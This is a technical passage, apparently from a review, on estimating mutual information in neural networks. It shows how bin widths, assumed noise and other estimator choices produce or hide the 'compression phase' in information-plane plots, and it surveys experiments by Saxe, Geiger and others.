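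Fano's inequality can also be used to check published plots. Geiger describes a network that Fang and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, with a reported accuracy of 96.93%. They estimated I(T;Y) for its last layer at about 1 bit. At that accuracy, the inequality requires about 3.0 bits, so if the accuracy is right, the estimate is about 2 bits too low.

However, a high I(T;Y) does not guarantee accuracy. Under the dataset reading, every layer of the untrained 2017 networks already had all the label information, even though their predictions came from random weights. As in the three-bit example, a layer may contain the information in a form that the remaining layers do not use. Amjad and Geiger compare two networks whose outputs both contain the full 1 bit about a two-class label. Thresholding the output at ½ recovers the whole bit from the first network but 0 bits from the second.

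### What a sample can certify

Suppose the true I(X;T) is finite but large, as it is for digital images, and a researcher has only samples. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on what any method can guarantee in this situation. Consider a procedure that takes N samples of two variables and returns a number. Suppose that, whatever the distribution, this number is at or below the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. Then for every distribution and any N of at least 50, the number it returns is, with a probability of at least 96%, no larger than

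2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits

The paper gives the limit as 2 ln N + 5 nats, where N is the number of samples. For the 60,000 images in the MNIST training set, the limit is about 39 bits. Doubling the sample raises it by 2 bits, so certifying 100 bits would take roughly 90 trillion samples.

The proof resembles the birthday problem. Suppose we draw 1,000 samples from a distribution so spread out that no value ever repeats, and another 1,000 from a distribution with only 100 million equally likely values. The second set has about a 0.5% chance of containing a repeat, so the two sets will nearly always look alike. But the second distribution's entropy is only about 27 bits, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A procedure that must be right about the second distribution therefore cannot report more than about 27 bits for the first, however large the true value is.

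This rules out large guaranteed lower bounds based on samples alone, including those from neural estimators, which train a second network to maximize a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published proof that one such estimator, MINE, needs only a moderate number of samples.

The theorem still allows a larger bound if the bound assumes something about the distribution. For example, the proof that I(X;T) is infinite assumes continuous inputs and uses the known form of the network, whereas a sample could never establish that I(X;T) is infinite. An estimate without a guarantee may also be close to the true value. McAllester and Stratos propose one that estimates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. The ceiling does not prevent us from measuring I(T;Y) for ten classes, because that quantity never exceeds 3.32 bits, although other sources of error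 remain.

### Labels that are a function of the input

The bottleneck itself would pose a difficulty even if I(X;T) were finite and known exactly. Kolchinsky and colleagues study the case where each input has exactly one label, which gives the information curve its corner at H(Y). They stress that their results are unrelated to infinite mutual information and to estimation error.

For β above 1, two inequalities show why the objective always selects that corner:

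I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) I(T;Y) ≥ (1 − β) H(Y)

The first holds because T cannot carry more information about the label than about the input. The second holds because I(T;Y) is at most H(Y) and 1 − β is negative. A representation that copies the label reaches the lower limit, so it is optimal for every β above 1. Ordinary cross-entropy training, which does not penalize I(X;T), corresponds to an infinite β. All the representations on the flat part of the curve then have the same objective value, so the objective does not favor a compressed one.

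Squaring the compression term restores a gradual choice. Minimising

I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y)

makes each further bit about the input cost more than the one before. On the diagonal part of the curve the two coordinates are equal, so the minimum is at β/2 bits until it reaches the corner. With ten equal classes, β = 2 selects 1 bit, β = 4 selects 2 bits, and any β above about 6.6 selects the corner.

In 2018, Kolchinsky and colleagues demonstrated the difference on MNIST, using a two-neuron bottleneck layer with added noise to keep I(X;T) finite. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, where the layer kept about 11.5 bits of information about the input; one tight cluster for each digit; and a single cluster for everything. The jump to a single cluster came at a β of about 2.2 instead of the predicted 1, which they attribute to imperfect optimisation. With the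 squared objective, the ten clusters merged gradually as they changed β, going to six, then three, then one.

The merged clusters were not meaningful, though. One solution with three clusters put the digit 1 in one, the digit 7 in another and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently. The theory predicts this, because a representation that groups similar classes, such as border collies and golden retrievers, may have the same two coordinates as one that discards the label at random, like the partial copies in the three-bit example. A layer's position on the curve is therefore not evidence that it has learned anything about how classes resemble each other.

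A little label noise does not remove the problem. If the joint distribution of inputs and labels is within a small distance ε of one with deterministic labels, the solutions for all β stay within a distance on the order of ε log₂(1/ε) of a single corner. For ε = 0.01, this is about 0.07 bits, ignoring a constant factor.

### The reply in the 2017 paper

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby anticipated part of this. In a section on what they call the crucial role of noise, they propose making the rule random. For deterministic networks, they treat each neuron's sigmoid output as a probability, so an output of 0.9 means that the neuron emits a 1 with probability 0.9 and a 0 otherwise.

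If a neuron actually emits a random 1 or 0, with its output as the probability of a 1, its information about the input is no longer infinite. It carries at most 1 bit, and the amount depends on the weights. If the output is 0.5 for every input, the neuron carries no information. If the output is 0.1 for half the inputs and 0.9 for the rest, it carries 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits, and if those values are 0 and 1 instead, it carries 1 bit. Larger weights push the outputs towards 0 and 1, so they raise the information in this example. This interpretation is natural for the output layer, because the cross-entropy loss already treats the output as the probability of a label. Amjad and Geiger recommend the same interpretation for networks trained on the bottleneck objective, but they doubt that the compression term is of much use there, since a random guess at one of M classes carries at most log₂ M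 bits about the input.

Hidden layers are different. A tanh activation can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, but the network does not use it as the probability of a random bit. It passes the activation itself to the next layer, which can use its full precision. Random bits sampled from the activations would describe a different network, one with real noise inside. These bits need not even satisfy the data processing inequality from layer to layer, because each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's activations, not from the bits.

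The experiment did not use this reading for its hidden layers either, since the plotted values came from the 30 bins. The softened labels do not affect I(X;T), which depends only on the inputs and how the network transforms them. If X stood for the clean pattern, noise added to the input could have made I(X;T) depend on the weights, but the calculation used the 4,096 patterns without noise.

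## How the choice of estimator shapes the plot

In a deterministic network, the true I(X;T) is infinite or almost always constant. Any steady left or right movement of a point in the plot therefore comes from something the researcher added to get a finite number, such as bins, noise assumed only for the calculation, or a second network. Each addition makes the estimate depend on the distances between activation vectors, which do not affect the true mutual information.

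### Binning

The binning estimator replaces each activation vector with its pattern of bins, q. If p̂(q) is the share of the N samples with the pattern q, and p̂(q,y) is the share that also has the label y, the two estimates are

Î(X;T) = −Σ p̂(q) log₂ p̂(q)

Î(T;Y) = Σ p̂(q,y) log₂ [ p̂(q,y) / (p̂(q) p̂(y)) ]

The hats mark estimates. The free setting is the width of the bins.

Suppose a layer has one neuron, with activations of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35 for four inputs of class A and 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95 for four inputs of class B. The eight inputs are equally likely and all have different activations, so the layer's true position is (3,1). The table gives the estimated position for three bin widths, with the first bin starting at 0.

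| Bin width | Activations that share a bin | Estimated position | After dividing the activations by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | (3,1) | (0,0) |
| 0.5 | All four in each class | (1,1) | (0,0) |
| 1 | All eight | (0,0) | (0,0) |

In the last column, all the activations are divided by ten and the next layer's weights are multiplied by ten, so the network computes the same function as before. But the eight activations now lie between 0.005 and 0.095, so bins of width 0.1 no longer separate them. The estimated mutual information falls by 3 bits for the input and 1 bit for the label, although the next layer still receives the same information. Bins of width 0.01 would return the point to (3,1). Geiger notes that widening the bins and shrinking the activations have equivalent effects. In a ReLU network, dividing a layer's incoming weights and biases by ten also divides its activations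 by ten.

The position of the bins also affects the plot. Bins of width 0.5 with edges at 0.2 and 0.7 split the activations into groups of two, three and three, and one group contains activations from different classes. This moves the point from (1, 1) to about (1.56, 0.66).

Real networks show the same sensitivity. Saxe and colleagues trained a tanh network as in the 2017 experiment and reproduced the compression phase with the original 30 bins. When the researchers instead used bins of equal width in the neuron's weighted sum, before tanh, most layers showed no compression. In terms of activations, these bins are very narrow near −1 and 1, where the activations of a saturated neuron crowd together. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits, and only the smallest layers near the output compressed, close to the end of training.

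ReLU activations have no upper limit, so there is no natural range to divide into bins. Saxe and colleagues first trained the whole network, then found the smallest and largest activations at any epoch and divided the range between them into 100 bins. With this rule, one very large activation late in training widens the bins for every earlier epoch. The bins for a ReLU network and a tanh network can also have quite different widths.

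Binning may also explain why the points in many plots first move right. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, point out that networks usually start with small weights, so their activations are small and occupy only a few bins. The estimate of I(X;T) therefore starts low and rises as the activations spread out. They did not see this initial rise in networks whose activations are single bits, where small random weights already produce varied patterns.

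### Kernel density with assumed noise

Another way to get a finite number is to imagine that Gaussian noise with variance σ² blurs every activation. The network itself runs without the noise, which exists only in the calculation. If the N samples are the only possible inputs, the blurred representation is a mixture of N Gaussians, one centred on each activation vector. The entropy of such a mixture has no simple formula, but Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, derived bounds on it from the distances between its components. For the blurred representation, which we can write as T + noise, they give

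I(X; T + noise) ≤ −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

I(X; T + noise) ≥ −(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ [ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 8σ²) ]

Here ‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖ is the distance between the activation vectors of inputs i and j. The sum over j is a soft count of the inputs whose activations lie near tᵢ. If the vectors are all far apart, each count is 1 and both bounds equal log₂ N. If all the vectors coincide, each count is N and both bounds are 0. The two bounds are also equal when the vectors form tight, well-separated clusters. Ten clusters of equal size give log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, however many inputs they contain.

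To estimate I(T;Y), one applies a formula to all the samples, then to each class separately, and subtracts the average of the class results from the first result. This is only an estimate, because the difference between two upper bounds is not a bound.

The free setting is the noise variance, which Saxe and colleagues set to σ² = 0.1. For the eight activations above, this gives lower and upper bounds of 0.32 and 0.86 bits on the information about the input. With σ² = 0.0001, both bounds are 3 bits. Dividing the activations by ten lowers the upper bound from 0.86 to about 0.015 bits with σ² = 0.1, and from 3 to about 2 bits with σ² = 0.0001.

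The width of the layer matters too, because squared distances add up over neurons. Suppose the activations for two inputs differ by 0.1 in every neuron, and σ² is 0.1. In a layer with one neuron, the two inputs are almost indistinguishable, and each adds 0.95 to the other's soft count. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, each adds only e⁻⁵⁰, which is almost zero. The estimate for a wide layer can therefore be log₂ N regardless of how training changes the layer. Saxe and colleagues gave the later hidden layers of their MNIST network only 20 neurons each for a similar reason, because the estimate is more accurate in few dimensions.

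### Nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour estimators measure how crowded the samples are. To estimate the entropy of a layer with d neurons, one finds the distance rᵢ from each activation vector to its k-th nearest neighbour and computes

Ĥ(T) = (d/N) Σ log₂ rᵢ + log₂ V + [ψ(N) − ψ(k)] / ln 2

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The free setting is k.

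Saxe and colleagues applied this formula with k = 2. The formula gives an entropy, which differs from I(X;T) by an unknown constant if we again imagine the same noise for every input. The method can therefore show a fall in the estimate but cannot place a layer on the horizontal axis. The entropy of a continuous variable can also be negative. For the eight activations with k = 2, the formula gives 0.48 bits, and dividing the activations by ten gives −2.85 bits. The drop is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and for a layer with d neurons it would be d times as large.

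Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004) built an estimator of mutual information itself on the same entropy estimate, which they review in *Estimating Mutual Information*. They avoided subtracting separate entropy estimates because the errors would probably not cancel. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) describes the procedure in three steps:

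1. For each sample, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, judging closeness by both variables together.
2. Count the samples that lie within this distance in the first variable alone.
3. Count the samples that lie within it in the second variable alone.

*Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) gives the formula for a version with a separate distance for each variable. In bits, with nₓ and nₜ for the two counts and angle brackets for the average over samples, it is

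Î(X;T) = [ψ(k) − 1/k − ⟨ψ(nₓ) + ψ(nₜ)⟩ + ψ(N)] / ln 2

If X and T are unrelated, many samples are close in one variable but not in the other, so the counts are large and the estimate is near zero. If X and T are closely related, the same samples are neighbours in both, so the counts are near their minimum of k. Because of this minimum, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N.

Duplicate samples can drive these entropy estimates to minus infinity, because rᵢ is 0 when a sample coincides with its k-th neighbour. This can happen in tanh networks, where strongly saturated neurons round to exactly 1 or −1. Saxe and colleagues added 10⁻¹⁶ to every distance to keep the logarithm finite. A duplicate then contributes log₂ 10⁻¹⁶ (about −53 bits) per neuron to the average, so a few duplicates can look like strong compression.

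### Neural lower bounds

MINE, short for mutual information neural estimation, trains a second network to recognise which activations belong to which input. This second network, often called the critic, takes an input and an activation vector and returns a score f. For any such function,

I(X;T) ≥ E[f(x,t)] over matched pairs − log₂ E[2^f(x,t)] over shuffled pairs

A matched pair is an input with its own activations, and a shuffled pair is an input with the activations of another input drawn at random. Training adjusts the critic to maximize the right-hand side of the inequality, and the final value of that side is the estimate. The inequality comes from the Donsker–Varadhan representation, a standard result about the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

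Here the free settings are the critic's size, its training time and the number of samples. When the inputs are continuous and I(X;T) is infinite, there is always a better critic that raises the bound further. Distances between activations affect the result indirectly, because they determine how steeply the critic's score must change to tell the activations apart. If we divide the eight activations by ten, the score has to change ten times as steeply, and a critic with limited size or training time may fail to separate them.

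The second average also limits how large the estimate can be in practice. This average is taken over N shuffled pairs, so it is at least 1/N of its largest term. The estimate cannot exceed log₂ N unless the critic scores some matched pairs higher than every shuffled pair in the sample. In that case, the average may badly underestimate the true expectation, and the estimate may not be a valid lower bound.

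### Matrix-based Rényi entropy

Rényi entropy is a family of measures that includes Shannon's entropy as a limiting case. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy* (Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues, 2019) uses a version that is computed from a table of similarities between samples and needs no probabilities.

1. Fill an N × N matrix A with the entries Aᵢⱼ = (1/N) exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / σ²), where σ is the kernel width.
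2. Compute the eigenvalues λ of A. They are never negative and add up to 1, so one can treat them like probabilities.
3. Calculate the entropy S(A) = −Σ λ log₂ λ.
4. Do the same for the inputs and for the matrix A_X ∘ A_T, which multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and rescales the result so that its eigenvalues again add up to 1.
5. Combine the three entropies: Î(X;T) = S(A_X) + S(A_T) − S(A_X ∘ A_T).

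If all the activation vectors are far apart compared with σ, every eigenvalue is 1/N and the layer's entropy is log₂ N. If they all coincide, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. Wickstrøm and colleagues computed their estimates on batches of 100 samples, so the entropy could not exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

One kernel-based method chooses the kernel width for each hidden layer by trying values between 0.1 and 10 times the average distance between samples in the batch and keeping the one whose similarities best match the classes. Because the range of candidate widths scales with the activations, dividing a whole layer by ten should leave the estimate nearly unchanged, which is an advantage over a fixed bin width or noise variance. The estimate still depends on how tightly the activations cluster. But the method uses the labels to set the scale and adjusts the scale during training,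 so a point in the plot can also move because the kernel width has changed.

Wickstrøm and colleagues consider their estimator better suited to wide layers because the theoretical bound on its error does not depend on the number of dimensions. However, this cannot be a bound on the distance from the true I(X;T), because that value is usually infinite for continuous inputs. The estimator approximates a different quantity with some similar properties.

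### Why a later layer can appear to know more

The rescaled example also shows how estimates can violate the data processing inequality. Suppose the layer with activations between 0.005 and 0.095 feeds a single linear neuron with a weight of 10, which restores the original values. With bins of width 0.1, the first layer is plotted at (0,0) and the next at (3,1), so information about the input appears to increase from 0 to 3 bits between layers, which the inequality rules out.

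A binned estimate can show more information in the second layer than in the first without violating the data processing inequality, because the second layer computes its activations from the first layer's exact activations, not its binned ones. The inequality guarantees that the binned second layer has no more information than the exact first layer, but not that it has no more than the binned first layer. Saxe and colleagues make the same point about assumed noise. For the ordering to hold, the noise added to one layer would have to pass through the network to the next, and the calculation would then describe a network that is actually noisy.

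A violation in a published plot is therefore not necessarily a programming error. An orderly plot also does not confirm that the values are right, since binning alone can put the layers in the expected order. In the 2017 networks, a layer with two neurons and 30 bins per neuron had 30² = 900 possible patterns, so its estimate could not exceed 9.8 bits, even though the true value for every hidden layer was 12 bits.

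### Why a better estimator does not settle the matter

Wickstrøm and colleagues recount an early dispute over whether ReLU networks show compression. Saxe and colleagues had found none, but Noshad and colleagues found some using a different estimator, and suggested that the earlier one might not have been accurate enough. Saxe and colleagues replied, in the later version of their paper, that choosing the noise or the bins is a separate question from how accurately one then estimates the mutual information.

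A linear neuron makes the reply concrete, because no estimation is necessary. Let the input X be a single Gaussian number with variance 1, let the hidden activation be wX, and assume noise with variance σ². The exact information is

I(X; wX + noise) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²)

With w = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the information is 1.73 bits. Dividing w by ten and multiplying the next weight by ten leaves the network's output unchanged but lowers the information to 0.07 bits. Both values are exact for the assumed noise, but the network itself contains no noise, so there is no basis in it for choosing one noise variance over another.

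This also rules out comparing plots from different estimators point by point. A layer at 5 bits in a binned plot may have nothing in common with a layer at 5 bits in a matrix-based plot, especially if one study used 10,000 samples and the other batches of 100. Even with one estimator, a fixed bin width is coarse for a layer with small activations and fine for a layer with large ones. Saxe and colleagues conclude that mutual information may no longer provide a common scale for comparing different architectures, which was one of the method's main attractions.

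Agreement between estimators is also weaker evidence than it looks. Saxe and colleagues obtained qualitatively similar results with estimators based on binning, assumed noise and nearest neighbours. But all three respond to the spacing of the activations, so their agreement supports a conclusion about spacing and does not independently confirm that information was lost.

### Geiger's review

Geiger systematically compared the published studies in a review first posted in 2020 and published in a journal in December 2022. His table has 20 entries and records the architecture, activation function, training method, dataset and estimator of each, and whether the estimate of I(X;T) showed compression. Compression appeared in six entries and did not appear in five. The results were inconsistent in the other nine, for example because they changed with the activation function. The results are listed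 below by estimator.

| Estimator | Entries | Compression observed | Inconsistent | Not observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binning, alone or with another method | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Kernel density only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Matrix-based kernel methods | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MINE | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other variational bounds, alone or with another method | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Other methods | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

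All eight entries that used binning found compression in at least some cases, whereas five of the other twelve found none. However, the studies also differ in their networks. Of the nine entries that tested both tanh and ReLU, one observed compression, two did not, and six had inconsistent results. Among the seven that used only ordinary fully connected networks, one observed compression, one did not, and five had inconsistent results. All three that studied only VGG16 or ResNets, which are deep image classifiers, observed compression without using binning. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of the estimator from that of the architecture.

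On whether compression causes generalisation, two entries made supporting claims, six made opposing claims, one made both, and eleven made none.

Geiger's main conclusion is that compression in the plots is usually compatible with geometric compression, in which activations shrink towards a point or gather in clusters. Loss of information can often be ruled out by proof. In the eight-point example, shrinking moves the layer's position in the plot from (3,1) to (0,0). If the four activations in each class instead drew together around 0.2 and 0.8 without quite coinciding, a suitable bin width would give (1,1), lowering the estimate for the input but not the one for the label. The layer loses no information in either case, because all eight activations remain distinct.

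The estimate of I(T;Y) helps to distinguish clustering by class from shrinking activations. With ten equally common classes, an estimate of I(X;T) near 3.3 bits and a high estimate of I(T;Y) suggest one cluster per class. If both estimates fall towards zero while the network remains accurate, the activations have probably become small compared with the bins.

Geiger credits Goldfeld and colleagues with the related argument that training really produces clustering, and that the entropy of the binned activations is a reasonable measure of it. They also argued that convolutional networks cluster their activations too, but that the plots do not show this because the layers have too many dimensions. Geiger makes the broader but more cautious claim that shrinking or clustering is consistent with the compression seen with many estimators. This does not prove that either occurred in every case, and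 confirming it would require looking at the activations or the distances between them.

He sees this as a new justification for the information plane, as a picture of the geometry of training. The idea is sensible, though it makes bits an odd unit for the axes. One can also measure the average distances within and between classes directly, without choosing a bin width.

Later work has largely accepted the warning about estimators. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites the review for the point that the choice of estimator profoundly affects the results. Nothnagel and Geiger go further and describe many earlier analyses as unreliable, even on the simple question of whether a compression phase exists.

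### What to demand of a plot

Before reading anything into the path of a layer, a reader needs to know several things about how the researchers drew it.

- Which estimator they used, and the value of its free setting. A bin width or noise variance means little without the typical size of the activations, and the reader should also know whether the setting changed between layers or epochs.
- How many samples they used, and whether these came from the training set. The number N fixes the ceiling at log₂ N bits for binning and for kernel density estimates. For 10,000 test images, the ceiling is 13.3 bits.
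- How many neurons each layer has. With 30 bins per neuron, a layer of ten neurons has about 590 trillion possible patterns, so a few thousand samples can easily all land in different ones.
- Whether the plotted values of I(X;T) sit at log₂ N. Nothnagel and Geiger found that estimates for binary layers saturate there when the layer is too wide for the sample.
- Whether the path survives a change of setting, such as halving and doubling the bin width.

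A layer whose binned estimate of I(X;T) is log₂ N gives no evidence for or against compression, because its activations could move much closer together without any two sharing a pattern of bins. Its vertical position is also uninformative, because when every sample has its own pattern and only one label, the estimate of I(T;Y) equals the entropy of the labels in the sample. In the eight-point example with bins of width 0.1, shuffling the labels at random among the eight activations would still give (3,1). Under such an estimator, a network could learn its task perfectly without showing any fitting phase, which is why Geiger warns that a real improvement in fit may not be visible in the plot.

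## Controlled experiments on what causes compression

When an estimate of I(X;T) falls during training, the cause could be the activation function, the training algorithm, the task or the estimator. The 2017 experiment could not separate these causes because it used tanh networks, SGD and 30 bins throughout. Saxe and colleagues started from the original code and changed one factor at a time. They presented the results at ICLR in 2018 and published an extended version in a journal in 2019.

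Both versions deny that the 2017 claims about two phases, generalisation and gradient noise hold in general, but their explanations differ. In the conference abstract, Saxe and colleagues attribute a layer's path mainly to the activation function. In the journal abstract, they add that the three claims "reflect assumptions made to compute a finite mutual information metric". In this later account, the activation function matters only in combination with the bins or the assumed noise.

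### Replacing tanh with ReLU

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the 2017 result with tanh in the hidden layers. When they used ReLU there instead, the estimate of I(X;T) rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Both networks performed well on test data. Kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimates, averaged over 50 training runs, showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU.

They also tried two less common activation functions. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), flattens on both sides like tanh but more slowly, and it produced modest compression. Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), is a smoothed ReLU and produced none. This gradation is better evidence that saturation causes compression than the contrast between tanh and ReLU alone, since those two functions differ in many ways.

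On MNIST, they trained networks with hidden layers of 1,024, 20, 20 and 20 neurons and applied the kernel estimator to the 10,000 test images. The tanh network compressed, but the ReLU network did so only in its final layer, which used sigmoids. This result is weaker than the one on the 12-bit task. It comes from a single training run, because the calculation required a lot of computation. Geiger also notes that the ReLU estimates ended at the ceiling of log₂ N in every layer, where they cannot show whether the activations are drawing closer together.

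According to Geiger, two other groups also found compression in fully connected networks with tanh and none with ReLU. But tanh does not guarantee compression. Abrol and Tanner trained a 200-layer tanh network on MNIST, and the mutual information estimates for all but the last layer quickly reached their maximum possible value and stayed there.

Replacing tanh with ReLU changes both how a network trains and how its activations fall into bins. Saxe and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the tanh network and changing only the bins. When they spaced the bins evenly in the weighted sum before tanh, most of the compression disappeared. Because the network was unchanged, its activation function cannot be the whole cause of the compression. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen later confirmed in *Information Bottleneck* that different ways of binning lead to qualitatively different results.

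### One neuron with a growing weight

A model with a single hidden neuron shows how tanh and binning together produce compression. The input X is a standard normal variable, the neuron computes tanh(wX), and 30 equal-width bins between −1 and 1 turn the output into a discrete variable T. Because X determines T, I(X;T) equals the entropy of T, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which can be computed without sampling.

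If a bin runs from bᵢ to bᵢ₊₁ and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the probability of landing in that bin is

pᵢ = Φ(tanh⁻¹(bᵢ₊₁)/w) − Φ(tanh⁻¹(bᵢ)/w)

The first bin above zero ends at 1/15, and the inverse tanh of 1/15 is about 0.067. With w = 0.05, inputs between 0 and 0.067/0.05 = 1.34 therefore land in this bin, which has probability 0.409. The next two bins have probabilities 0.087 and 0.004, and the rest are practically empty. The first three bins above zero contribute 0.528, 0.307 and 0.029 bits. Doubling the sum to include the matching bins below zero gives 1.73 bits.

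The same calculation for larger weights gives the following values.

| Weight w | Activations in the two central bins | Activations in the two outermost bins | I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 0% | 1.73 |
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 4.88 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 87% | 2.04 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 99% | 1.15 |

At w = 1, the activations spread almost evenly over the bins, and the information is close to its maximum of log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits. At w = 100, nearly every activation is close to −1 or 1, so T contains little more than the sign of X, which is 1 bit. The information also approaches 1 bit as w shrinks towards zero, because the activations fall into the two bins on either side of zero.

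The model has no labels, training data or learning algorithm. Increasing one weight is enough to make the binned I(X;T) rise and then fall. Without the bins, I(X;T) is infinite at every weight in the table, so the neuron loses no information about its input as w grows.

With ReLU, half the inputs give an activation of exactly zero, and the other half give activations that spread out in proportion to w. With fixed-width bins, the estimate keeps rising as w grows. Once the positive activations cover many bins, doubling w adds 1 bit for the positive half of the inputs, or half a bit on average.

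Two observations connect the model to real training. Weights usually start small, and a tanh network with small weights is nearly linear because tanh is almost a straight line around zero. To learn a nonlinear task, the network must increase its weights until at least some neurons leave this nearly linear range. Saxe and colleagues also plotted their tanh network's activations during training and found that those in the last three layers ended up mostly in the top and bottom bins. In the ReLU network, the share of zeros stayed roughly constant while the positive activations spread out.

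Saturation could also explain the timing in the 2017 experiment. The gradient for a saturated neuron's incoming weights is small because changing the weighted sum hardly changes the activation. Training therefore slows at about the time the binned estimate starts to fall, and neither event has to cause the other.

If growing weights produce the fall in the estimate for tanh, they also produce the rise for ReLU. Geiger points out that ReLU activations start small and then cover a growing range, which raises the estimate when the bin width is fixed. The lack of compression in the ReLU plots is therefore no better evidence about information than the compression in the tanh plots.

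### Training without gradient noise

Saxe and colleagues tested whether gradient noise causes compression by training networks on the same data with and without it. With noise, each update used one randomly chosen example. Without noise, each update used the total error over all the examples, so the only randomness was in the initial weights. The tanh networks compressed robustly with both methods, while the ReLU networks did not compress with either. A linear network also followed similar paths in the information plane with both methods.

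So gradient noise is not necessary for compression in these networks, though it may add to compression in others. Geiger cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which the output layer compressed more strongly with SGD than with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had linked the start of compression to a drop in the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, but Saxe and colleagues found this drop in every setting they tried, including the ReLU networks that did not compress. It appeared even in a linear network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, whose weights grew throughout training. Small initial weights all have to grow, so the gradients from different examples point in similar directions at first. Near the minimum of the training error they no longer do, so the ratio has to fall whatever happens to the representation.

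Saxe and colleagues also objected to the weak inference in the diffusion argument from the spread of the weights across training runs to the uncertainty about the input, H(X|T), within one run. For example, let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let T = wX, and suppose that training leaves w at 1 in half of all runs and at −1 in the other half. The final weight then has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two values. Yet in any single run T identifies X exactly, so H(X|T) is zero. Only an observer who does not know which run produced T is uncertain about X. This uncertainty does not apply to the next layer of a trained network, because that layer was trained together with this particular w.

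### Linear networks with an exact answer

Compression could also occur without saturation if a layer discards information by making its neurons highly correlated or by ignoring some directions of the input. The one-neuron model cannot show either effect, so Saxe and colleagues studied deep linear networks, whose layers only compute weighted sums.

They generated the data with a "teacher", a fixed random linear map from 100 Gaussian inputs to one output, plus noise that no student could predict. A "student" network with 100 hidden neurons then learned to imitate it. Because the teacher is known, the student's error on new data has an exact formula and needs no test set. The information is exact too, once one assumes noise in the hidden layer:

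I(X; T + noise) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + vᵢ/σ²)

Here vᵢ is the variance of the activations along their i-th principal direction, and σ² is the variance of the assumed noise, which Saxe and colleagues set to 1. If the student learned to ignore a direction of the input, the corresponding term would shrink towards zero.

The total information about the input rose during training, and the student generalised well with little overfitting. A deeper student with five hidden layers of 50 neurons also showed no compression. These results depend on the assumed noise but not on the quality of an estimator.

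This setting is special because all the input directions have the same variance and the teacher's weights are independent of each other, so no direction stands out as one to ignore. Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that in real tasks the inputs with the most variance may also be the most relevant, and that they did not investigate this case.

### Compression with overfitting, generalisation without it

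The same experiments separate compression from generalisation. In linear networks, overfitting is worst when the number of training examples matches the number of inputs. Saxe and colleagues trained a student under this condition, and its test error rose substantially while its information about the input, as in the student that generalised well, did not fall. (The paper gives 100 inputs and 100 examples for both students, although it blames the overfitting on exactly this match, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.)

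They also trained tanh networks on 30% of the patterns of the 2017 task, and these overfitted modestly but compressed substantially. Together with the earlier results, this gives examples of networks that compress and networks that don't, both with and without overfitting.

| | Generalises well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of I(X;T) falls | tanh, ordinary training set | tanh, 30% of the patterns |
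| Estimate of I(X;T) does not fall | ReLU; linear student | Linear student with matched numbers of inputs and examples |

The result in the top right cell was predictable, because the 2017 networks trained on 5% of the patterns had also compressed while they overfitted. The result in the bottom left cell is stronger evidence against the theory, because if a network can generalise well without compressing, good generalisation does not always depend on compression.

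The table shows that neither property requires the other, as these estimates measure them. The experiments do not rule out that compression sometimes helps, because none of them changed compression while keeping everything else about a network the same.

### Ignoring irrelevant inputs

If some inputs carry only noise, a network that generalises well has to ignore them, and this ought to reduce its information about the input. The results so far seem to conflict with this reasonable intuition. Saxe and colleagues tested it with a linear teacher that gave 70 of its 100 inputs a weight of zero.

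The student's information about all 100 inputs together did not show a compression phase. Its information about the 30 relevant inputs increased strongly. Its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs first grew, then fell while the student was still fitting the relevant ones.

One neuron is enough to see how the total can rise while one part falls. Let R be a relevant input and S an irrelevant one, both with variance 1, and let T = aR + bS plus assumed noise with variance 1. Then

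I(R,S; T) = ½ log₂(1 + a² + b²)

I(S; T) = ½ log₂[(1 + a² + b²)/(1 + a²)]

With a = b = 1, T carries 0.79 bits about the two inputs together and 0.29 bits about S. If training raises a to 3 and leaves b, the weight on S, at 1, the total rises to 1.73 bits. The information about S falls to 0.07 bits because the larger contribution from R makes S harder to distinguish.

This experiment is the most favourable to the original idea, because the student comes to carry less information about task-irrelevant parts of the input. But this decrease happens without a separate phase, and it does not show on the horizontal axis of the information plane, which combines task-relevant and task-irrelevant information.

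### Replies and a different estimator

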